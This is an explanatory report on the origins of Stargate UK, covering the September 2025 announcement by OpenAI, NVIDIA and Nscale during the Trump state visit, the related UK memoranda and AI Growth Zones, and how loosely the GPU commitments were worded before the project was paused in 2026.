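# How Stargate UK began: the September 2025 state visit and the UK–US technology deals

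## What was Stargate UK, and who was involved?

Stargate UK was a plan to run OpenAI's artificial intelligence models on computers in Britain. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced it on 16 September 2025 with NVIDIA, the American chip designer, and Nscale, a British data centre company then less than sixteen months old. The British government publicised the plan alongside a new technology agreement with the United States as Donald Trump was arriving for a state visit. On 9 April 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing the project, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

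The main purpose of Stargate UK was to locate the computers that run OpenAI's models in the UK. A hospital, a bank or an intelligence agency may care much more than an ordinary ChatGPT user about where those computers are, because the law of the place that holds the data can affect who may see it. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) says the project is for "specialist use cases where jurisdiction matters", such as critical public services, research projects, national security partnerships and regulated industries such as finance.

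### Who was to do what

OpenAI was the intended customer. Nscale would supply the computing capacity, and OpenAI would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs to begin with.

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip originally designed to draw images on screens. It does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time, which AI models need for both training and use. Most large AI models run on GPUs, so companies often describe the size of a computing project by the number of GPUs it uses.

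"Offtake" is a term from energy and mining for an arrangement in which a buyer agrees to take some of the output of a project that someone else builds and owns, such as the power from a wind farm. Here the output is computing capacity. A signed offtake agreement matters to a builder because it shows lenders where the revenue will come from. OpenAI said it would "explore" offtake, which is well short of signing an agreement.

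NVIDIA was the chip supplier and promised access to its most advanced GPUs. Its Grace Blackwell chips use designs from Arm, a company headquartered in the UK. NVIDIA (2025) announced on the same day that it and Nscale would install GPUs around the world, including in Britain. Nine days later NVIDIA invested in a new Nscale funding round, which made it a part-owner of Nscale as well as a supplier.

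The UK government backed Stargate UK politically but did not fund it. OpenAI described the project as a partnership with NVIDIA and Nscale, and ministers were not party to it. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2025), a House of Commons Library briefing for members of parliament, noted that the government gave no direct financial help for building data centres and concentrated on removing obstacles to them. Ministers could instead contribute publicity and a favourable designation for one of the sites. The government's press release of 16 September, *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, presented Stargate UK as a "major deal" between a British firm and two leading American ones.

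### Nscale and its short record

Nscale was to provide the data centres and the machines in them. A data centre is a warehouse-like building that houses computer equipment. Its size is usually measured by the maximum electrical power it can draw, in megawatts, because the power supply limits how much equipment can run there. Clark and colleagues cite a government estimate that Great Britain had 1.6 gigawatts (1,600 megawatts) of capacity in 2024 in co-location data centres, whose owners rent out space to other companies. Running at full capacity all year, those sites would use as much electricity as about 5.2 million average households, or roughly 3,200 homes per megawatt. London had 1,048 megawatts of that capacity, while the North East of England, where the partners expected to put some of Stargate UK, had 17.

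Nscale (2025) called Stargate UK "an overarching infrastructure platform", meaning a project spread over several sites. It named only one location, Cobalt Park, in the North East. In the same press release, Nscale announced a separate project with Microsoft at Loughton in Essex, which was to have 50 megawatts of capacity and 23,040 GPUs at first. Loughton was for Microsoft's cloud business and was never part of Stargate UK. Microsoft has since withdrawn from it (DCD, *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*).

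Nscale grew out of a cryptocurrency business. Its parent, Arkon Energy, mined Bitcoin, which means running computers to earn new coins. DCD's *GPU cloud firm Nscale launches offering access to AMD GPUs* traces Arkon back to a 5-megawatt site in Brisbane, Australia, in 2021. Arkon then bought a 30-megawatt data centre in Norway, doubled its capacity, and expanded into Ohio. Bitcoin mining and AI use different chips, but both depend on cheap power and buildings full of computers that give off a lot of heat. When Nscale launched in 2024, it sold computing time from Arkon's hydroelectric-powered site at Glomfjord in Norway, and Josh Payne was chief executive of both companies. At the time, Nscale most prominently advertised chips from AMD, NVIDIA's rival, though it also offered some NVIDIA models.

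Computer Weekly's *Nscale explained* gives the fullest account of the company's position in 2025. Nscale was incorporated on 29 May 2024. Four of its seven directors lived in the United States, two in the UK and one in Australia, and most of the infrastructure it had built was in Norway. It raised $155 million from investors in December 2024. In January 2025 it said it would invest $2.5 billion in British data centres over three years. It also said it had bought its first British site, at Loughton, which it then hoped to open in late 2026.

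British ministers were enthusiastic about Nscale early on. In January 2025, a government press release called it "one of the UK's leading AI companies", though it was about eight months old and had not yet had to file accounts. Two days later, another release called it a leading "home-grown" success. Computer Weekly could not find the basis for the first description and doubted the second because of where Nscale's directors lived and where its data centres were.

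Stargate UK depended on Nscale to build quickly in Britain, where the company had built very little by September 2025. Even so, people with money at stake were confident about what it might do next. OpenAI had already chosen Nscale as a partner for a similar project in Norway, and on 25 September 2025 investors led by the Norwegian industrial company Aker put in another $1.1 billion.

### Where the name came from

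The original Stargate was an American project, far larger than Stargate UK. On 21 January 2025, OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced a new company that intended to spend $500 billion over four years on AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately (OpenAI, *Announcing The Stargate Project*, 2025). The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, the software and cloud company Oracle, and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, became chairman. Construction was already under way in Texas.

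Stargate UK shared its name and some of its suppliers with the US Stargate project, but OpenAI set it up differently. In its British announcement, OpenAI did not mention a new company, list any shareholders or give a sum of money.

A programme called OpenAI for Countries linked the two. OpenAI (2025) launched it on 7 May 2025 as "a new initiative within the Stargate project", saying that many governments had asked for their own Stargates. OpenAI offered to help countries build data centres within their borders, to provide their citizens with a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and to raise a fund for local start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate worldwide. OpenAI would coordinate all of this with the US government and wanted ten national or regional projects in the first phase.

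OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the project in the United Arab Emirates as the first Stargate outside the United States, with partners including the Emirati company G42, Oracle, NVIDIA and SoftBank. A project in Norway followed in the summer, and in September OpenAI introduced Stargate UK as the programme's "latest rollout".

The British version was narrower than the range of options OpenAI had set out in May 2025. OpenAI offered computing capacity and promised to bring its training scheme, the OpenAI Academy, to the UK to support a government goal of improving the AI skills of 7.5 million workers by 2030. Its announcement did not include a start-up fund, a national edition of ChatGPT or any British investment in Stargate elsewhere.

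### The AI Opportunities Action Plan and the AI Growth Zones

The British government wanted more data centres before OpenAI proposed any. Within days of winning the July 2024 election, Keir Starmer's government asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur and chair of the state's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to write an AI strategy. The government published the resulting *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) on 13 January 2025, eight days before the American Stargate announcement. The plan's 50 recommendations covered computing power, data, skills, AI in public services and support for British AI companies. Clifford's slogan was that the UK should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", and both Nscale and the government were still repeating it in September.

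Clifford accepted that Britain would not own or operate most of the computing power it used. He divided the supply into sovereign compute, which the public sector owns or allocates; domestic compute, which private companies own and operate within the UK; and international compute, which the UK would access through agreements with friendly countries. The sovereign part would almost certainly be the smallest. He wanted to attract private and foreign capital for the domestic part, mainly through AI Growth Zones.

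An AI Growth Zone is an area the government designates for data centres, where it helps with the two most common causes of delay, getting planning consent and connecting to the electricity grid. The UK government accepted the idea in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), published on the same day as the plan itself. It chose Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as the first zone, with a 100-megawatt data centre that might grow to 500 megawatts.

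Other places had to apply. Under the rules in the UK government's *AI Growth Zones* (2025), local authorities, data centre developers and energy firms could all put sites forward. A site needed:

- access to at least 500 megawatts of power by 2030, which is nearly a third of Great Britain's entire co-location capacity in 2024
- at least 100 acres of land available for building by 2028
- planning permission, or a credible plan to get it by 2028

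The government also warned applicants that its ability to speed up power connections was "extremely limited", and that a site was unlikely to be viable if it relied mainly on ministers to get it connected much earlier.

In September 2025, ministers announced an AI growth zone in the North East and said they expected Cobalt Park to host some of the first Stargate UK machines. The more valuable benefits of zone status were promised only that November, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025). The department called grid connections the biggest single obstacle to the zones. It promised ways to reserve grid capacity for them, and electricity discounts from April 2027 of up to £14 per megawatt-hour in the North East. None of this was on offer when OpenAI and its partners made their announcement. By January 2026 there were five zones,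 according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*.

### Three kinds of document

Much of the confusion about Stargate UK comes from mixing up documents that different people wrote for different purposes. Two of them are memoranda of understanding, which record what the parties intend to do together. A memorandum of understanding can carry political weight and lead to contracts, but it is usually not legally binding.

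OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the technology secretary of the time, Peter Kyle, signed a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the British government in July 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The text is in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). The American and British governments signed another, the Tech Prosperity Deal, at Chequers, the prime minister's country residence, during the state visit. Its full text is in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom. Stargate UK does not appear by name in either memorandum, and was announced by the companies themselves.

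The UK government's press release of 16 September made the agreement with Washington, £31 billion of company investment pledges and Stargate UK hard to tell apart, because it put all three under a single headline about a "US-UK pact". The two governments did not sign their memorandum until two days later.

| Document | Date | Parties | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI memorandum | Published 21 July 2025 | DSIT and OpenAI | Voluntary and not legally binding |
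| Company announcements, including Stargate UK | 16 September 2025 | OpenAI, Nscale, NVIDIA and other companies, each speaking for itself | Public statements of plans, not contracts |
| Tech Prosperity Deal | Signed 18 September 2025 | The governments of the United States and the United Kingdom | No legally binding obligations and no commitment to spend money |

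## How did OpenAI and the UK government arrive at the announcement?

By May 2025, the British government wanted private companies to build data centres in its AI Growth Zones, and OpenAI wanted governments to host their own versions of Stargate. They announced nothing concrete together until September. In between, NVIDIA signed two modest agreements with the government, OpenAI signed a short and very loose one, and OpenAI and Nscale started a project in Norway. Hurried negotiations followed in the days before Donald Trump's visit.

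### NVIDIA's memoranda of June 2025

NVIDIA reached an agreement with the British government at London Tech Week, an annual industry conference, six weeks before OpenAI reached its own. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a stage there with Keir Starmer. Huang described Britain as a "Goldilocks" environment for AI, with the right mix of expertise, infrastructure and opportunity. According to UKTN (2025), he also committed NVIDIA's resources to strengthening Britain's computing infrastructure and its supply of AI talent.

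The two documents that NVIDIA signed with DSIT on 9 June were much narrower than that. The first, UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI* (2025), is about telecoms. NVIDIA intended to give British universities access to its software, computing equipment and training for research on AI in mobile networks, including 6G, the planned successor to 5G. DSIT would bring the researchers together. Chris Bryant, the telecoms minister, signed for the government, and Ronnie Vasishta, head of NVIDIA's telecoms business, signed for the company.

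Vasishta also signed the second, the UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI skills* (2025), this time with Feryal Clark, the minister for AI. It covers workshops, online courses and teaching materials.

Neither memorandum committed NVIDIA to supplying a specific number of GPUs or mentioned OpenAI or Nscale. Both left resources and timelines to later agreements. Verdict reported that David Hogan, an NVIDIA vice-president, said the agreement had no "direct monetary value". NVIDIA's commercial plans were separate, and *NVIDIA Unveils New UK Partnerships at London Tech Week* (Jackson, 2025) reported that the company would also supply GPUs to two cloud companies.

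AIwire (2025) later presented NVIDIA's September plans for Britain, including Stargate UK, as part of the collaboration that Starmer and Huang had announced in June. That reasonably describes the relationship between the government and the company, but the June memoranda did not commit anyone to the September plans.

### The OpenAI memorandum, section by section

The OpenAI memorandum, which DSIT published on 21 July 2025, is only about 500 words long. It has four sections.

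Section 1 is a general statement about the promise of AI. DSIT and OpenAI wrote that their partnership would support Britain's goal of building "sovereign AI", which they explained as ensuring that the UK keeps doing critical AI research and takes an active part in developing the technology. In September, by contrast, OpenAI used "sovereign" mainly to describe computers located in Britain.

In Section 2, on using AI in government and business, the two sides agreed to look for ways that advanced models could help civil servants, small businesses and people navigating public services. They named justice, defence and security, and education technology as possible areas. By OpenAI's account, the government had already used its technology to build a chatbot that advises small businesses on official rules. Several tools in Humphrey, the civil service's AI assistant, also used it, including one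 that sorts public responses to consultations.

Section 3, the part relevant to Stargate UK, covers infrastructure. Under it, OpenAI "will work with DSIT to identify potential routes" to deliver the infrastructure priorities in the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. This "may include exploring OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones" and other joint efforts to strengthen Britain's ability to train, evaluate and deploy new models. The two sides "may also explore avenues" for building research infrastructure in Britain.

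In Section 3 of the memorandum, OpenAI and DSIT agreed to look for options together, and the firmest wording is "will work with". The section does not name a site, a number of GPUs, a sum of money or a date, and the memorandum does not mention Nscale, NVIDIA or Stargate. A reader in July could have learned that OpenAI might be interested in the growth zones, but not that it had a project in mind.

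Section 4 covers the exchange of technical information. OpenAI already worked with the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The two sides said they might extend this with a new information-sharing programme, joint safety research and work on safeguards.

The memorandum ends by stating that it is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements", meaning that it leaves such agreements unaffected, and that it "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". Signing therefore did not give OpenAI any right to government contracts, and DSIT remained free to buy from OpenAI or its competitors.

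OpenAI openly called the memorandum a set of "non-binding commitments to explore". Its announcement did not mention the growth zones, although they were the part of the memorandum closest to what OpenAI later did. Peter Kyle, who signed for the government, was more expansive, saying the partnership would bring more of OpenAI's work to Britain, create well-paid jobs and drive investment in infrastructure.

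The July memorandum was also fairly routine. By March 2026, the government had signed AI memoranda with Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Cohere and Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to a ministerial answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament (*Government Departments*, 2026). The two NVIDIA memoranda end with almost the same words as OpenAI's. The July signing is therefore weak evidence that anyone was already negotiating Stargate UK.

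One criticism of the memorandum was about public data. Section 2 raises the possibility of OpenAI working in areas such as justice and defence, where the state holds very sensitive records, but the word "data" does not appear in the text. On 29 August, a parliamentary question asked what DSIT was doing to protect public data when it worked with a commercial company. In a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *OpenAI* (2025), Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the department, said on 17 September that the government was "committed to transparency, security, and the responsible use of emerging technologies". By then OpenAI had announced Stargate UK, which made the question of which data would go where more pressing.

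### Stargate Norway

OpenAI and Nscale first worked together on a Stargate project in Norway, in the same summer as the memorandum. Sacra's *Stargate Norway gives Nscale credibility*, a short analysis by an investment research firm, describes a joint venture between Nscale and the industrial company Aker at Narvik, in northern Norway. OpenAI was to be the first customer. The partners aimed to install 100,000 NVIDIA GPUs by the end of 2026, starting with a 20-megawatt phase that would cost about $1 billion.

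The British plan gave the companies the same roles, so by September OpenAI had a partner it knew and an arrangement it could reuse.

Conditions in the two countries were different, though. Narvik has hydropower, a cool climate and little local competition for electricity, and Aker brought local experience of power supply and permits. In Britain, Nscale had no comparable industrial partner in the plan, and OpenAI expected to spread the project over several sites. The Norwegian target was also more than three times the 31,000 GPUs that OpenAI said Stargate UK could eventually reach.

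Sacra argues that the Norwegian deal strengthened Nscale's business, because building data centres without a customer is speculative. With OpenAI signed up as the first customer, Nscale would find it easier to raise money and win more customers. This is an analyst's judgement, but it fits what happened next, as Aker led Nscale's funding round that September.

### The week before the visit

The first public signs of a British project came in the week before Trump's arrival, when Bloomberg reported that Altman and Huang planned to pledge support for billions of dollars of investment in British data centres during the visit. Its unnamed sources, described as "people with knowledge of the matter", said OpenAI and NVIDIA were teaming up with Nscale. Energy Connects carried the report under the title *OpenAI, Nvidia CEOs to Announce UK Data Center Investments*.

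Other outlets added details, some of which turned out to be wrong or at least incomplete:

- The Independent wrote that the government was thought to be supplying the energy for the project. Neither OpenAI nor the government announced anything of the kind on 16 September.
- Il Sole 24 Ore, relaying the Financial Times, expected the companies to launch Stargate UK at Blyth in Northumberland. OpenAI instead named Cobalt Park, near Newcastle. Blyth was the site of a separate development by the American investment firm Blackstone.
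- Windows Central, relaying Politico on 15 September, described a "British Stargate" involving OpenAI, NVIDIA and Blackstone together. The government's press release the next day stated that Blackstone's investment was separate.

These reports probably confused two projects in the same growth zone, but the plans may also still have been changing. According to the news aggregator Particle News, the parties had not reached a final agreement in the week before the visit, and neither the companies nor the government had confirmed the details.

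Il Sole 24 Ore described the two governments as rushing to finish agreements on nuclear reactors, AI data centres and whisky. Britain had just dismissed its ambassador in Washington, Peter Mandelson, over links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Liz Kendall had also replaced Kyle as technology secretary earlier in September, so she presented Stargate UK to the public even though Kyle had signed the OpenAI memorandum.

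### 16 September: the announcements

A state visit is the most formal kind of visit by a foreign leader, with the King as host. Its fixed timetable gave everyone involved a deadline. Trump arrived on Tuesday 16 September with the heads of several American technology companies (Nolan, 2025, *Big Tech companies pledge $42 billion in U.K. investments*).

That afternoon, the government sent reporters a press release about a new AI Growth Zone in the North East. The release was under embargo, so they could read it but not publish until a set time. A reporter at The Teesside Lead, a local news site, was surprised that it did not mention Teesside, which had seemed likely to get a zone first.

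The embargo seems to have ended at 10:30 pm on 16 September. Nscale put that time on its release, and MLex's *OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale to launch AI compute project Stargate UK* (2025) timed the government's statement at 21:30 GMT, which is 10:30 pm in British summer time. OpenAI and NVIDIA also dated their announcements 16 September. The UK Government's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* was published on 16 September but dates the announcement the 17th. This explains why later accounts differ by a day.

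The companies and the government clearly coordinated their releases. The OpenAI, Nscale and government releases all include the same statement from Altman, and the Nscale and government releases also share a statement from Huang. The table lists everyone quoted in the three releases.

| Speaker | Position | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | OpenAI, Nscale, UK Government |
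| Jensen Huang | Chief executive, NVIDIA | Nscale, UK Government |
| Josh Payne | Chief executive, Nscale | Nscale, UK Government |
| Keir Starmer | Prime minister | Nscale |
| Satya Nadella | Chief executive, Microsoft | Nscale |
| Liz Kendall | Technology secretary | UK Government |
| Kim McGuinness | Mayor of the North East | UK Government |
| Chris Day | Vice-chancellor, Newcastle University | UK Government |
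| James Seppala | Chairman, Blackstone Europe | UK Government |

None of the three politicians mentioned OpenAI or Stargate UK by name in their statements. Kendall spoke about jobs and "a potential £30 billion" for the North East, made up of £10 billion from Blackstone for Blyth and £20 billion that future partners might add. McGuinness talked about schools, apprenticeships and the region's data centres. In Nscale's release, Starmer welcomed "these major announcements" collectively. Altman did name Stargate UK, which he described as building on a government that had "quickly recognized the potential of this technology".

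### 17 and 18 September: Windsor and Chequers

Wednesday 17 September was the ceremonial day, with a state banquet at Windsor Castle in the evening. TechRepublic's *Trump's UK Visit* reports that a delegation of American technology executives was at the castle. Before the banquet, Huang held a press conference in London. *Huang chips in £500m for AI start-up to boost Britain* (Ralph and Sellman, 2025) reports that NVIDIA had agreed to invest £500 million in Nscale in return for shares, and quotes Huang as saying Nscale "could be a national champion for the UK".

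This was a much more definite commitment than any OpenAI had made the night before. It went to Nscale as a company, so Nscale could use it for projects with Microsoft or in other countries as well as for Stargate UK.

On Thursday 18 September, Trump and Starmer signed the Tech Prosperity Deal at Chequers, which covers cooperation in AI, quantum technology and nuclear energy. The same day, the American telecoms agency, NTIA (2025), announced a memorandum with Britain on implementing the deal.

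On the 18th, NVIDIA also announced Huang's promise of £2 billion for British start-ups that make or use AI. GamesBeat's *Nvidia partners with Nscale on 300,000 GPU AI infrastructure project* gives the figure as $2.7 billion. The money was not part of Stargate UK, and NVIDIA was working with venture capital firms such as Accel and Balderton Capital to provide it. NVIDIA's *The UK's 'Goldilocks Moment for AI'* describes a celebration with more than 500 guests from start-ups, investors, universities and industry.

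Stargate UK had been public for about a day and a half when the two leaders signed their agreement. Nothing in the companies' plan legally depended on the signing.

### What each side gained from the timing

None of the parties explained in their releases why they chose the state visit, but the advantages are fairly easy to see.

The British government could announce a large investment alongside its diplomatic news. Thousands of chips and a new growth zone near Newcastle were easier to explain to voters than a non-binding agreement on scientific cooperation. The announcements also let ministers show progress on the Action Plan, which relied heavily on private money, and gave Kendall a major launch within weeks of her taking office.

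The benefit for the American government was commercial. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) notes that one aim of the Tech Prosperity Deal was to promote exports of data centres and AI models. American chips running American models in Britain were an example of such exports. The agreement between the governments has been harder to complete, and in October 2026 Kirkwood described its revival as only partial.

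Stargate UK was something OpenAI could use to please both the US and UK governments. OpenAI had promised to coordinate its OpenAI for Countries programme with Washington, and it called Stargate UK "a major step forward in the US-UK technology partnership". It also gained another country for the programme and some goodwill from the UK government, to which it hoped to sell more of its services. OpenAI committed to little in return, because it had only said it would explore renting the GPUs.

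NVIDIA stood to sell the chips and, according to AIwire, expected up to 120,000 to be operating in Britain by 2026 across all its partners' projects.

Nscale probably gained the most. Despite its short record, it appeared in press releases alongside the prime minister and the heads of OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft. NVIDIA's £500 million investment followed the next day, and the funding round led by Aker came the following week. It is impossible to tell how much of that money depended on the visit, because investors must have been talking to Nscale for some time beforehand.

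The timing also had drawbacks for Britain. *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, a commentary from the London defence and security think tank RUSI, raises the concern that Britain depends on American capital to meet its technology ambitions. It also warns that the executives' close but potentially volatile relations with Trump's political movement expose British infrastructure to political uncertainty. Launching the project at a state visit made those relations more visible.

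The deadline may also have affected what OpenAI announced. If the parties really had no final agreement a few days earlier, that would help explain why OpenAI announced an intention to explore offtake rather than a signed contract. This is a guess, because companies often announce such projects before signing contracts, with or without a state visit.

### Who proposed pairing OpenAI with Nscale?

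It remains unclear how OpenAI and Nscale came to work together. OpenAI may have chosen Nscale, Nscale may have approached OpenAI, NVIDIA may have brought its two customers together, or British ministers or officials may have encouraged the partnership. There is no answer in the OpenAI memorandum, the September announcements or ministers' later statements to parliament.

OpenAI wrote that Stargate UK "follows the MoU we signed with the UK Government in July 2025", which gives only the order of events. Some later coverage overstates the link. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* describes the project as "based on" a memorandum with the government, but the memorandum shows at most that OpenAI and DSIT had agreed to discuss infrastructure, possibly including growth zones.

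The Norwegian project is the best evidence for a private origin. OpenAI and Nscale already knew each other by the summer, so they did not need a British minister to introduce them. But the government may still have played a role. Ministers had been promoting Nscale as a British success since January and wanted to attract companies to the growth zones, so they had reasons to encourage OpenAI to use Nscale in Britain as well. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the three companies were working together but not how that had come about.

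The government has since described such projects as private business. In March 2026, a parliamentary question asked what checks DSIT had made before announcing Nscale's earlier promise to invest $2.5 billion in Britain. In Parallel Parliament's *Nscale* (2026), Narayan replied that delivery and commercial plans "are for the lead private sector investor to confirm", but did not describe any checks. In April, after OpenAI paused Stargate UK, another question asked how DSIT would prevent further withdrawals of AI investment. The government replied similarly that "decisions on investment are a matter for private companies".

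These answers are about who is responsible for delivering the projects. Ministers could truthfully give them whether or not they had encouraged OpenAI and Nscale to work together in Britain. Letters, meeting records or first-hand accounts from 21 July to 16 September would be better evidence of whether they did. These sources might also show when the British talks began, and whether DSIT looked into Nscale's ability to build the project before publicising it.

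## How much computing capacity was promised, and how firmly?

In its announcement of 16 September 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "will explore offtake up to 8,000 GPUs in Q1 2026" and mentioned "the potential to scale to 31,000 GPUs over time", but it did not promise to put any GPUs in Britain. Nscale's release uses almost the same wording. The 31,000 GPUs make up a good part of the much larger totals in other announcements that day.

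### What the wording left open

Almost every phrase in OpenAI's sentence carries a qualification:

- "Will explore" commits OpenAI only to considering a deal. If it had held talks with Nscale and then decided against renting anything, it would have kept its word.
- "Offtake" came without a price, a rental period or a minimum amount.
- "Up to 8,000" is a maximum, so a deal for 500 GPUs would also have fitted.
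- "In Q1 2026" is ambiguous. The more natural reading is that the GPUs would be available between January and March 2026, but it could also mean that OpenAI would do its exploring then.
- "The potential to scale" leaves open what would trigger an expansion and who would decide on it.
- "31,000" seems to include the first 8,000, because Nscale counted 31,000 and not 39,000 when it added up its British plans.
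- "Over time" sets no deadline.

OpenAI did not have to rent the GPUs and, as far as the announcements show, Nscale did not have to keep any for it. The companies did not announce an option, which would have given OpenAI a definite right, such as the right to rent a set number of GPUs at an agreed price.

NVIDIA was more definite about the hardware. It said in its release that Stargate UK "will feature" Blackwell Ultra GPUs running in Nscale's British data centres "by 2026", and that OpenAI "is expected to use" them. But NVIDIA did not say how many GPUs Stargate UK would have, and it ended the release with the usual legal warning that forward-looking statements "are not guarantees of future performance".

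### Microsoft's firmer commitments

Nscale used much firmer language about its other large British project, in Loughton. In the same release that describes OpenAI as exploring offtake, Nscale wrote that it and Microsoft "have entered a commitment" on the Loughton site. It gave the exact number of GPUs, the model (NVIDIA's GB300), the power capacity and a delivery date in the first quarter of 2027.

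A signed contract is firmer still, and Nscale had one in Norway. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Microsoft signed a five-year, $6.2 billion agreement that September to rent part of the Narvik data centre, where OpenAI was also due to be a customer.

| | OpenAI, Stargate UK | Microsoft, Loughton | Microsoft, Narvik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | "Will explore offtake" | "Entered a commitment" | Signed contract |
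| Amount | Up to 8,000 GPUs, possibly 31,000 later | 23,040 GPUs at first | Part of the site's capacity |
| Timing | First quarter of 2026, then "over time" | Delivery in the first quarter of 2027 | Five-year term |
| Location | Several sites, with only Cobalt Park named | Loughton, Essex | Narvik, Norway |
| Value of the deal | Not given | Not given | $6.2 billion |

Firm public commitments did not guarantee delivery. Microsoft had made one for Loughton, but it pulled out in October 2026 over concerns about the power supply, according to Collins (2026), in *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*. OpenAI, by contrast, could pause Stargate UK without breaking any commitment it had published.

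Nscale's later accounts separate active contracts from those it had signed but not yet started. *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company had about $6.4 billion of active contracts, and $105.8 billion of both kinds combined. Neither figure would include an intention to explore a deal.

### How "explore" became "promised"

When OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, many news reports described the original plan in stronger terms than OpenAI had. ITPro reported in *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project* that the partners had detailed "plans to initially deploy around 8,000 GPUs". Quartz (2026) wrote that the project "called for deploying as many as 8,000". The Next Web (2026) wrote that the first phase "involved" offtake of approximately 8,000, and called the 31,000 an "ambition".

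The language was stronger again by July, when The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026) stated that Stargate UK had "promised" up to 8,000 GPUs, deployed in north-east England by the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI had not promised to deploy them, and it had expected to use several sites, including Cobalt Park. Computer Weekly avoided the problem by quoting Nscale's sentence in full.

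OpenAI announced the pause on 9 April 2026, nine days after the first quarter ended. By The Next Web's wording, the partners had missed a delivery date, whereas by OpenAI's wording, it had considered a deal and not gone ahead.

OpenAI should be held to its own wording, but the journalists had some excuse for reading it as a firmer promise. NVIDIA had written that the GPUs would be running by 2026, and the UK government had written that Nscale would partner with OpenAI "to deliver" the project. A specific number next to a specific quarter also looks like a delivery target, and the companies must have known readers would take it as one.

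### From 31,000 to 120,000

Nscale's headline figure for Britain was "up to 58,640" GPUs. It is the sum of three numbers in the same release:

| Project | GPUs | Share of total | What Nscale said about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft at Loughton | 23,040 | 39% | The companies had "entered a commitment" |
| Stargate UK at its maximum | 31,000 | 53% | OpenAI had "the potential to scale" to this |
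| NVIDIA DGX Cloud | 4,600 | 8% | Nscale "will" deploy them |
| Total | 58,640 | 100% | "Up to" |

DGX Cloud is NVIDIA's cloud service, which runs partly on other companies' machines. Nscale planned to offer some of the 4,600 GPUs to AI developers through an NVIDIA marketplace called DGX Lepton.

More than half of the total therefore came from the upper limit of a deal that OpenAI had not made. The total would have been 35,640 with Stargate UK at its initial maximum of 8,000, and 27,640 without it.

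The government and NVIDIA both rounded Nscale's figure to "up to 60,000" GPUs. The rounding was harmless, since NVIDIA expected "more than 24,000" GPUs at Loughton, slightly more than Nscale did, which brings the total to at least 59,600.

Both then counted the 60,000 towards a national total of 120,000. NVIDIA said this was how many GPUs Nscale, CoreWeave (an American cloud company) and others might install in Britain, for an investment of up to £11 billion. It did not publish a breakdown of the roughly 60,000 from companies other than Nscale. At its maximum, Stargate UK would account for about a quarter of the 120,000.

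The larger totals had less visible qualifications. In the summary at the top of its release, NVIDIA wrote "up to 120,000". Further down, it dropped the "up to" and wrote that 60,000 GPUs were "now being established in the U.K.". The government also left out "up to" when it wrote in its press release that NVIDIA and its partners would "deploy 120,000 advanced GPUs across the UK". That sentence gave no indication that about 31,000 of the GPUs depended on OpenAI first deciding to rent some and later deciding to rent many more.

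These totals also overlap. The 31,000 is part of the 58,640, which is part of the 120,000, so adding any of them together counts the same GPUs more than once. Nscale's British figure is about a fifth of the 300,000 GPUs it planned to install worldwide.

### How much power would it have needed?

The companies did not give a power figure for Stargate UK, but the Loughton plan allows a rough estimate. Nscale expected 50 megawatts of capacity there to support 23,040 GPUs:

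50,000 kilowatts ÷ 23,040 GPUs ≈ 2.2 kilowatts per GPU

At the same rate, 8,000 GPUs would need about 17 megawatts and 31,000 would need about 67 megawatts.

The estimate assumes that Stargate UK would have used similar chips, which is reasonable for the first phase because NVIDIA named Blackwell Ultra, the family that includes the GB300. Later phases might have used newer chips with different power needs. The estimate also assumes that Loughton's first GPUs would have used the full 50 megawatts. If Nscale had left some power spare, the true figure per GPU would be lower. But Nscale called the 50 megawatts "AI capacity", which may not include all of the cooling and other building services, so the demand on the grid could be higher.

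Seventeen megawatts is small by the standards of new AI data centres but large for the region. It equals the North East's entire co-location capacity in 2024, although Stargate UK would not have put all of its machines in the region. A constant load of 17 megawatts would use as much electricity as about 55,000 average homes, and one of 67 megawatts as much as about 215,000. Even 67 megawatts is less than a seventh of the 500 megawatts the government required of a site applying to become an AI Growth Zone.

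### Comparison with Norway and the United States

Stargate Norway was designed on a larger scale, although its 20-megawatt first phase was about the same size. At Loughton's ratio of GPUs to megawatts, that phase would have room for about 9,000 GPUs, and the full 100,000 that Sacra gives as the target would need around 217 megawatts.

SiliconANGLE puts the Norwegian site's expected power use at 520 megawatts, nearly eight times the estimate for Stargate UK at its largest. It also gives the number of GPUs as 10,000, probably a mistake for 100,000, since 10,000 would mean an implausibly high 52 kilowatts for each GPU.

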